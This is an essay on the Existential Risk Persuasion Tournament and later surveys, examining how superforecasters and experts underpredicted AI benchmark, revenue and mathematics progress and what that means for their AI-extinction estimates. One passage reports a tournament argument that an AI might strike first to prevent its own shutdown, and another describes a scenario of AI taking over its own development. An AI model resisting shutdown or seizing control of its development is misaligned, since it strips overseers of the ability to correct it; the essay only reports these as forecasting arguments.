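# Superforecasters' underprediction of AI benchmarks and what it implies for their AI-risk forecasts

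## The 2022 tournament and the case for trusting its low extinction numbers

Superforecasters are people who ranked near the top of earlier forecasting contests, mostly by predicting political and economic events a few months ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked a group of them and a group of subject experts how likely various threats were to wipe out humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

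Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored the questions whose answers had become known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Some readers conclude that nobody should now move their own estimate toward the 0.38% merely because superforecasters produced it. FRI and others answer that accuracy about AI test scores is weak evidence of who is right on extinction.

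### How superforecasters earned the name

The label "superforecaster" comes from four yearly tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to find the best way to get predictions from a crowd. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how thousands of the project's volunteers attached probabilities to more than 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in elite teams for the next round.

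Accuracy here means a low Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, counting 1 for what happened and 0 for what did not. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it does not. The top 2% mostly held their place the following year. If they had just been lucky, they would have fallen back toward the average. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, gives roughly 70% as the share who kept superforecaster status from one year to the next.

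IARPA's questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the organisers picked ones to which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, as Kokotajlo notes. A question about extinction by 2100 is outside both limits. If humanity survives the century, Brier scores will also hardly separate the two groups, because a forecast of 0.38% will score about 0.00003 and a forecast of 3% about 0.0018.

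### The design of the tournament

FRI's contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who did the same for AI risk, reverses the two numbers. That must be a slip, since Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering the question on AI extinction.

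The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., the commercial successor to the research project. Some had been superforecasters since the original tournaments, and others had done best in the company's later short-run contests. FRI found its experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Williams warns against treating the biorisk experts as a representative sample of their field, and the AI experts were recruited the same way. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, as did 19% of the superforecasters.

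Participants worked through four stages, starting with individual forecasts and written reasons. Later FRI grouped them into teams, which debated the numbers and wrote a shared page giving the best case for the team's median, the case for higher and lower figures, and the main points of disagreement. The published medians come from the last stage, after participants had had the chance to persuade one another. FRI offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive rationales that improved other people's forecasts.

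It is easy to pay forecasters for accuracy when a question closes in two years but impossible when it closes in 2100, and if the answer is extinction, no one will be alive to be paid. FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring for all dates after 2030. Each participant gave a probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The closer those predictions were, the higher the participant scored. Because the score depended only on predictions about other participants, FRI could calculate it as soon as the tournament ended. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed the method as a supplement to ordinary scoring in fields where feedback comes slowly.

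Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who are good at predicting informed opinion are also good at predicting events. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range forecasts, but says nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones.

### The forecasts

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. It also asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written widely on machine superintelligence, would affirm by a given date that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. AGI is roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities. The median forecasts were as follows.

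| Question | Group (number answering) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Superforecasters (27–32) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| | AI experts (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |
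| | All experts (12–15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

Some commentary in 2023 quoted 3.9% as the experts' figure for extinction from AI; the Forecasting Research Institute's median for the AI specialists alone was 3%. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that, across all causes, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

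In the AGI row, the experts' 9% for 2030 is the median of only five people, and it drops to 3% when experts from other fields are included. The answers also changed with the wording. When FRI's survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation, the median for 2070 was only 13% among superforecasters and 20% among AI experts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes another inconsistency. About 26% of superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at even odds or better, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within fifty years. Participants stopped updating their tournament forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

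Even so, on the Bostrom question most superforecasters who answered thought AGI more likely than not within the century, so their low extinction figure depends largely on what they expected to happen after AGI arrived. In the later survey, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% when the same respondents assumed AGI by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

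Superforecasters still took AI risk seriously despite giving extinction a low probability. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%) but much less likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%).

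Numbers this small are also somewhat hard to interpret. When FRI put extinction questions to the general public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the answers by about six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, because the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are comfortable with probabilities. But the employee acknowledged that researchers have hardly studied the forecasting of low probabilities.

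Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, despite financial incentives for persuasion. On the AGI question, the spread of the superforecasters' forecasts shrank by 42%, while the spread among the handful of AI experts roughly tripled. Participants who commented on FRI's announcement attributed the lack of persuasion to written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, replies that took a week to arrive, hasty notes and flagging motivation. Karger and colleagues suggest instead that people look for evidence confirming what they already think when there is less risk of an embarrassing score.

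### The argument for deference

For someone with no settled view on AI risk, the first reason to start from the superforecasters' number is their record. Few people have had their judgment measured so thoroughly. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying that the Good Judgment Project beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25 or 30 percent. Subject experts, by contrast, have a poor reputation as forecasters. In Tetlock's earlier study, which ran from 1987 to 2003, many experts did worse than chance and all did worse than simple algorithms.

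Another reason to trust the forecasts is the method behind them. Good Judgment trained its forecasters to start with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust from there. When the project asked trained forecasters which of its principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes was significantly associated with better forecasts. Williams shows forecasters using this method in the 2022 tournament. When asked about the chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, most teams started from the historical rate, commonly put at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several teams extrapolated this to a 20–24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters then went lower because they thought modern medicine had reduced the danger.

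AI has never caused an extinction, so a forecaster who counts past cases gets zero. The teams argued instead about mechanisms. Those with low estimates held that killing everyone would be logistically difficult, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to reach, and that humans would fight back. They also cited the poor record of past predictions about advanced AI. Those with high estimates answered that an AI might improve itself until such obstacles stopped mattering, that it might strike first to prevent its own shutdown, and that it would need to succeed only once. A preference for base rates favours the first set of arguments, but that preference has proved reliable on questions with past cases to count.

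Hadshar adds that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than domain experts. The way FRI recruited gives this some support, because people who already think a danger is grave are more likely to make a career of studying it and to answer an advertisement for a tournament about it. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This suggests that they associate with people who share their opinion.

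The reciprocal scores also support the lower estimates. In both groups, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people), which is below the figure for superforecasters as a whole. But superforecasters outscored experts solely because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups did equally well at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, as Hadshar points out, so the scores may measure acquaintance as much as judgment. Those ties also cast some doubt on the claim that superforecasters are less prone to groupthink than experts.

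### Whether superforecasters really beat experts

When FRI published its results in 2023, several readers objected that superforecasters' famous victory over experts rested on an unequal comparison between pooled forecasts from one group and individual or differently pooled forecasts from the other. Pooling alone makes forecasts more accurate, so we can't tell from such a comparison how much of the lead came from the forecasters themselves.

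The fullest version of this objection came a year earlier in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb Research (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022). It re-examined the study behind the 30% figure, by the IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues. The analysts had traded on an internal prediction market, where bets set a price that serves as the forecast, and trading was apparently thin. Good Judgment's entry was a statistical blend that weighted each person's latest forecast by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, then pushed the combined figure toward 0 or 1 to correct for the caution that averaging produces. The volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The volunteers in the blend also included ordinary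 participants as well as superforecasters.

Good Judgment accepted much of this. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two of the company's executives, wrote that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and that no market made up only of superforecasters existed in the year Goldstein studied. They stood by the overall result, a lead of 34.7% over the analysts' market across 139 questions. They also offered an indirect comparison with a superforecaster market that existed the following year. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the statistical blend, which had beaten the analysts the year before. The inference is reasonable but limited, because it combines two years with different questions, and finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than showing that the market and the blend were equally accurate.

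It is also unclear whether the analysts' market measured expertise. Intelligence analysts specialise, and a commenter on the Arb review observed that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might well have been betting on the price of the rouble. Better comparisons are scarce. In the best study that technicalities and Yagudin found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. The only study to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of earlier work, gave the forecasters an advantage of around 3%. Tetlock's study of 1987 to 2003 could not make such a comparison, because nobody had yet identified a group of skilled amateurs.

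The two reviewers remained 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but thought the claim that they also beat experts was poorly supported. They suggested that specialist knowledge might help in machine learning in particular, because predicting what larger models will be able to do requires understanding how such models improve. They gave this suggestion a 40% probability some months before the tournament began.

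## How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute published its scoring of the forecasts that September. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, although superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than experts had.

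### The four AI questions

Three of the questions were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems on which researchers score AI systems. MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, and a system has to work out each answer rather than choose from a list. MMLU measures breadth of knowledge with about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. QuALITY measures reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Its designers wrote the questions so that skimming would often lead to the wrong answer.

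The fourth question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants get nine hours over two days to write full proofs for six problems, and about one in twelve wins a gold medal. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had put on what happened:

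| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did, but still thought each less likely than not. Superforecasters gave less than a 2.5% chance to an Olympiad gold by an AI by July 2025, so their median year for it was later than that, as was the experts'.

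### How surprising the results were

The probability of "what happened" here means the probability of a result at least that good, because any exact score has almost no chance of coming true. On numerical questions such as the cost of training an AI, participants gave the values they thought the answer had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. Suppose a forecaster's 75% figure for a benchmark was a score of 70 and the 95% figure was 85. If the best system then scored 80, two-thirds of the way between them, the result fell at about the forecaster's 88th percentile, so the forecaster had given about a 12% chance to a score at least that high. For a date, the equivalent is the probability of the event happening by then.

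A figure of 12% on its own is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Good forecasters should see results in the top 12% of their range on about one question in eight, and it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

If the four questions were independent, bad luck would be a poor explanation for the superforecasters' results but a plausible one for the experts'. A well-calibrated forecaster's numbers in a table like this would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The superforecasters' four probabilities multiply to about 0.00003, and four numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 have a product that small only about 0.8% of the time. The experts' four multiply to about 0.002, and random draws have a product that small about 13% of the time.

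The four results were not independent, because large language models produced the surprises on all three benchmarks and also reached gold at the Olympiad. If the results were perfectly correlated, they would count as a single surprise, with a probability of roughly one in ten by the superforecasters' forecasts and one in four by the experts'. The evidence is stronger than one surprise but weaker than four independent ones.

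The Olympiad question was also unusual because it asked participants to forecast a date. It could resolve by 2025 only if AI won gold early, and would otherwise have stayed open. Excluding it raises the superforecasters' average to 12.2% and the experts' to 30%, and changes the 0.8% above to 4%. The superforecasters' result is still poor, but less dramatically so.

FRI's question about "advanced AI" stayed open. It concerns a single system that can, among other things, learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play and pass a two-hour Turing test against a questioner trying to expose it. Hadshar gives 2060 as the superforecasters' median date, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046 and their interval began in 2029.

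Only nine AI experts answered that question, and only five answered the one about Bostrom. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, replacing a couple of the experts could have noticeably changed the group's figures. The experts' lead on all four AI questions is therefore less reliable than it looks in the table.

The tournament's timing explains part of the error, because forecasting closed just before ChatGPT set off a rush of investment in language models. But forecasters are supposed to allow for such events, and the experts, who faced the same deadline, did so more than the superforecasters.

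### Spending, chips and algorithms

FRI also asked participants to forecast inputs to AI progress: how much the most expensive training run would cost by the end of 2024, how cheap computing power would be, and how much less computation it would take to train a program to classify images. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the median forecast for the training run as $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. About a third of those experts specialised in neither AI nor existential risk in general.

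Some of these forecasts looked wrong long before FRI published its scoring. Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* cites an estimate by Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022. This was more than superforecasters expected for 2024, but less than experts expected. The true record for training cost may have been higher, since labs could have had more expensive unreleased models.

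*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noted in 2023 that the current estimate of the price of computing was already outside the tournament's 90% interval. FRI had asked for the lowest price by the end of 2024. Because a record low can only fall, a forecast that had already failed in 2023 must have been too high, so participants underestimated progress here as well.

In the written rationales that Hadshar collected, forecasters who gave low figures for spending took the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier. One team thought that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had cost only $4.6 million, whereas the earlier trend implied at least $200 million by 2021. Teams also argued that cost-cutting at Meta and Google would limit spending, as would a shortage of training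 text, which one team expected to keep GPT-4 close in size to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from early 2022.

These observations were reasonable in 2022, but they led the forecasters to mistake a pause in spending for a plateau. Those at the high end followed Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who projected in a 2020 model of AI timelines that budgets would grow quickly until they reached the limit of what technology companies could afford.

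The superforecasters' longer-range forecasts were similarly cautious. Hadshar calculates that they expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year between 2024 and 2050, while experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch, extrapolating from past trends, used 34% to 91%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because Epoch drew on research that appeared after the tournament closed. Still, the difference matters for predicting when AI will transform the economy. Epoch's model gave a median date of 2036 with Epoch's own inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs. Slower growth in spending was the biggest reason for the later date, closely followed by slower progress in algorithms.

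Teams disagreed in a similar way about algorithms. In the seven years to 2019, researchers had cut the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image classification by a factor of 44. One team calculated that the same pace would bring the factor to 382 by 2024 and 9,768 by 2030. Sceptics replied that such rapid improvement usually slows. They also pointed out that nobody was submitting results to OpenAI's leaderboard for tracking efficiency, which suggested that researchers had lost interest in it.

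### Climate technology and the overall score

Forecasters overestimated progress on the climate questions, which suggests that they don't simply expect technology to move slowly. Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million.

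The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts on both climate questions, just as they had on AI. Staying close to the status quo made their forecasts less accurate on AI but somewhat more accurate on climate technology. FRI's results therefore give no reason to think that superforecasters are too conservative about technology in general, although they were too conservative about AI.

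The climate results also make the experts' success on AI harder to interpret. The AI scores fit the suggestion by technicalities and Yagudin that specialist knowledge might help in machine learning. They would fit equally well if experts tend to be optimistic about whatever technology they study, and that optimism happened to be right about AI. With only two fields to compare, it is hard to tell which explanation is correct.

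Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts working in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. This result gives little reason to defer to superforecasters over experts, or to experts over superforecasters.

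Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put the public sample at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Even so, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of a weapon, or about quantities that change slowly. Always predicting no change does very well on these questions, but it would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose fast. The easy questions may also help explain why the two groups scored about the same overall, since everyone who gives a low probability to an event that does not occur gets a similar score.

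The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is like moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

The tournament's extinction figures are medians, which can cancel individual errors only when those errors differ from person to person. If most forecasters err in the same direction, the median does too. The superforecasters' low probabilities on all four AI results suggest that most of them erred in the same direction.

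## Other records of forecasting AI, from 2021 to 2026

Forecasters had already underpredicted AI benchmarks a year before the tournament. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group created MATH, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores for June of each of the next four years. The record on MATH was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and AI reached about 68%. They had thought scores that high were very unlikely on either test. On a third test, recognising images altered to fool the system, AI improved a little more slowly than they had forecast.

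The forecasters had some excuses. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could enter, and the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. But Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. Its members had put a score of 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of their range for 2026. Steinhardt himself had thought even Hypermind's MATH forecasts too optimistic.

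In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023. This time the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. This is some evidence that specialist knowledge helps, but it comes from only two questions and one specialist. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, did slightly better than Steinhardt.

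The superforecasters in FRI's tournament seem to have been slow to notice the jump on MATH. Although AI had reached 50% in the summer of the tournament, in the first stage they gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts later, but not by enough.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved Metaculus questions from a set of 111 that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Prieto checked where each outcome fell in the Metaculus crowd's predicted range and found no sign of bias overall. But the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It had also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though that could have been chance.

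This pattern would fit a world in which AI gets better at tests faster than people put it to use. Prieto was wary of that reading. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months depends on when conference deadlines fall. The computing result also conflicts with the one from FRI's tournament, where participants expected the price of computing to fall more slowly than it did.

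### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
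| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Epoch AI calls the forecasts mostly accurate, which seems fair for a year in which the FrontierMath record rose from 2% to 41%. On Cybench, some forecasters argued that the test was hard instead of extending the trend. Others expected AI companies not to publish high scores, since these might suggest that their models were dangerous.

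These were unusual forecasters. The AI Digest found them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half of the group expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Expecting fast progress makes forecasters look skilful in a year when progress is fast. Optimism alone probably doesn't explain the result, though, because respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. The whole group also had to forecast only a year ahead, whereas the tournament's benchmark questions required forecasts more than two years ahead.

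FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In the first three rounds, superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where the two groups differed, superforecasters tended to expect slightly less progress.

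In mid-2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 94% by September 2026.

Within weeks, an AI model exceeded the panel's forecast for hard programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. A commenter on that post noted that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The experts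 had therefore expected about two correct answers and got five, which is less surprising than it sounds to say that the model reached the 2030 score about five years early. Todd reports that the record had risen to 53% by the end of 2025.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve another. *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20.4% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, and the superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%.

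A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This makes the forecasts look very poor. They were low partly because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which happens at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that this rule made a yes by 2027 almost impossible. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

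The 10% forecast for 2027 will probably turn out to have been too high, because the institute can't accept the Navier–Stokes solution before September 2028. The 2030 forecast is more informative. A solution had to appear by the end of 2028 to count, and panellists thought there was about a one in five chance that one would appear and be accepted in time. The Navier–Stokes solution appeared more than two years before that cut-off.

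Their written reasons also help to separate the effect of the rule from that of their views about AI. Many of those who gave low probabilities cited the two-year wait or the record of one solution in 25 years. Others argued, wrongly, that language models could only recombine known techniques, or that solving such a problem would take an entirely new kind of AI. Forecasters who gave higher probabilities cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. A rival company solved one about two months after that.

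Other forecasts were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. As a member of FRI's panel, Todd estimated a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Todd had expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having original ideas. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, months before the solution, the best human and AI forecasters put the chance of one that year at 5%.

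### Money, biology and the wider economy

Forecasters have also underestimated AI companies' revenue. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that correcting it would have raised a typical forecast to $19 billion at most. The respondents generally assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The following year, superforecasters also guessed too low. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

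In biology, the AI Digest's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many of them had doubted that AI could much help people with only basic training. Epoch AI links this to a biosecurity study FRI ran the same year, in which superforecasters and biology experts had both drastically underestimated how much AI could help. The study found that AI could already match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which most of the experts had expected to happen around 2030. The surprise was still about a test result, but the test was much closer to a real danger than school mathematics is.

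Forecasts about society have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern. They thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

People who forecast AI's abilities well have often done worse on its social effects. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots, then write out their reasoning, then act as agents, but most of his predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture failed. Nardo thinks this is because extending trend lines works for technical progress but not for politics.

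### Whether AI is a special case

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work in every other field seem to fail on it. Alexander writes that the best forecasters, who now include AI systems that match top humans on ordinary questions, underestimate AI progress every year. For other examples, Alexander cites Todd, who reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

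Forecasts can also overestimate the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd still considers the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

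Todd offers two explanations for the low forecasts. First, AI progress sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, Todd had misread how benchmark scores grow. While scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects a score of 10% to reach only 12%, because the earlier gain was two points, will guess far too low.

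Some experts told Alexander that there is no special problem to explain, and this view has some merit. If a single change in the pace of AI progress made most of the forecasts too low, the many failures Todd describes reflect far fewer independent mistakes. Todd's examples also come from a period when AI progress sped up, whereas Prieto's older and broader set of questions showed no overall bias.

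Forecasters have kept underpredicting AI progress on benchmarks and mathematics since 2021, even though they knew about the earlier errors. One participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress. If forecasters had fully learned from their mistakes, their forecasts should by now be too high about as often as too low. The AI Digest's respondents came close to that on benchmarks in 2025, so AI scores can probably be forecast. Most forecasters seem to have been too reluctant to believe that such rapid growth would continue.

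### How superforecasters have changed their minds

Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's impact. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) compares the answers of the people who responded both times. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

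Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do. FRI defined it as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster expects it by 2047 and the median expert by 2050. The superforecasters' two figures together imply a roughly 40% chance by 2047. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a median 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but the comparison is rough because the definitions differ.

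Superforecasters also expect faster progress on software than experts or the public do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled human and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The median superforecaster expected this "time horizon" to reach eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours for the end of 2026 and experts 3.4. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

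By late October, Todd thought AI was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. If so, even the superforecasters' estimate for 2026 was much too low, and AI may well reach eight hours before 2028. Forecasters who follow AI closely have struggled to predict the same measure. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how its author's mid-January forecast for tasks that AI completes half the time already looked too conservative by early March.

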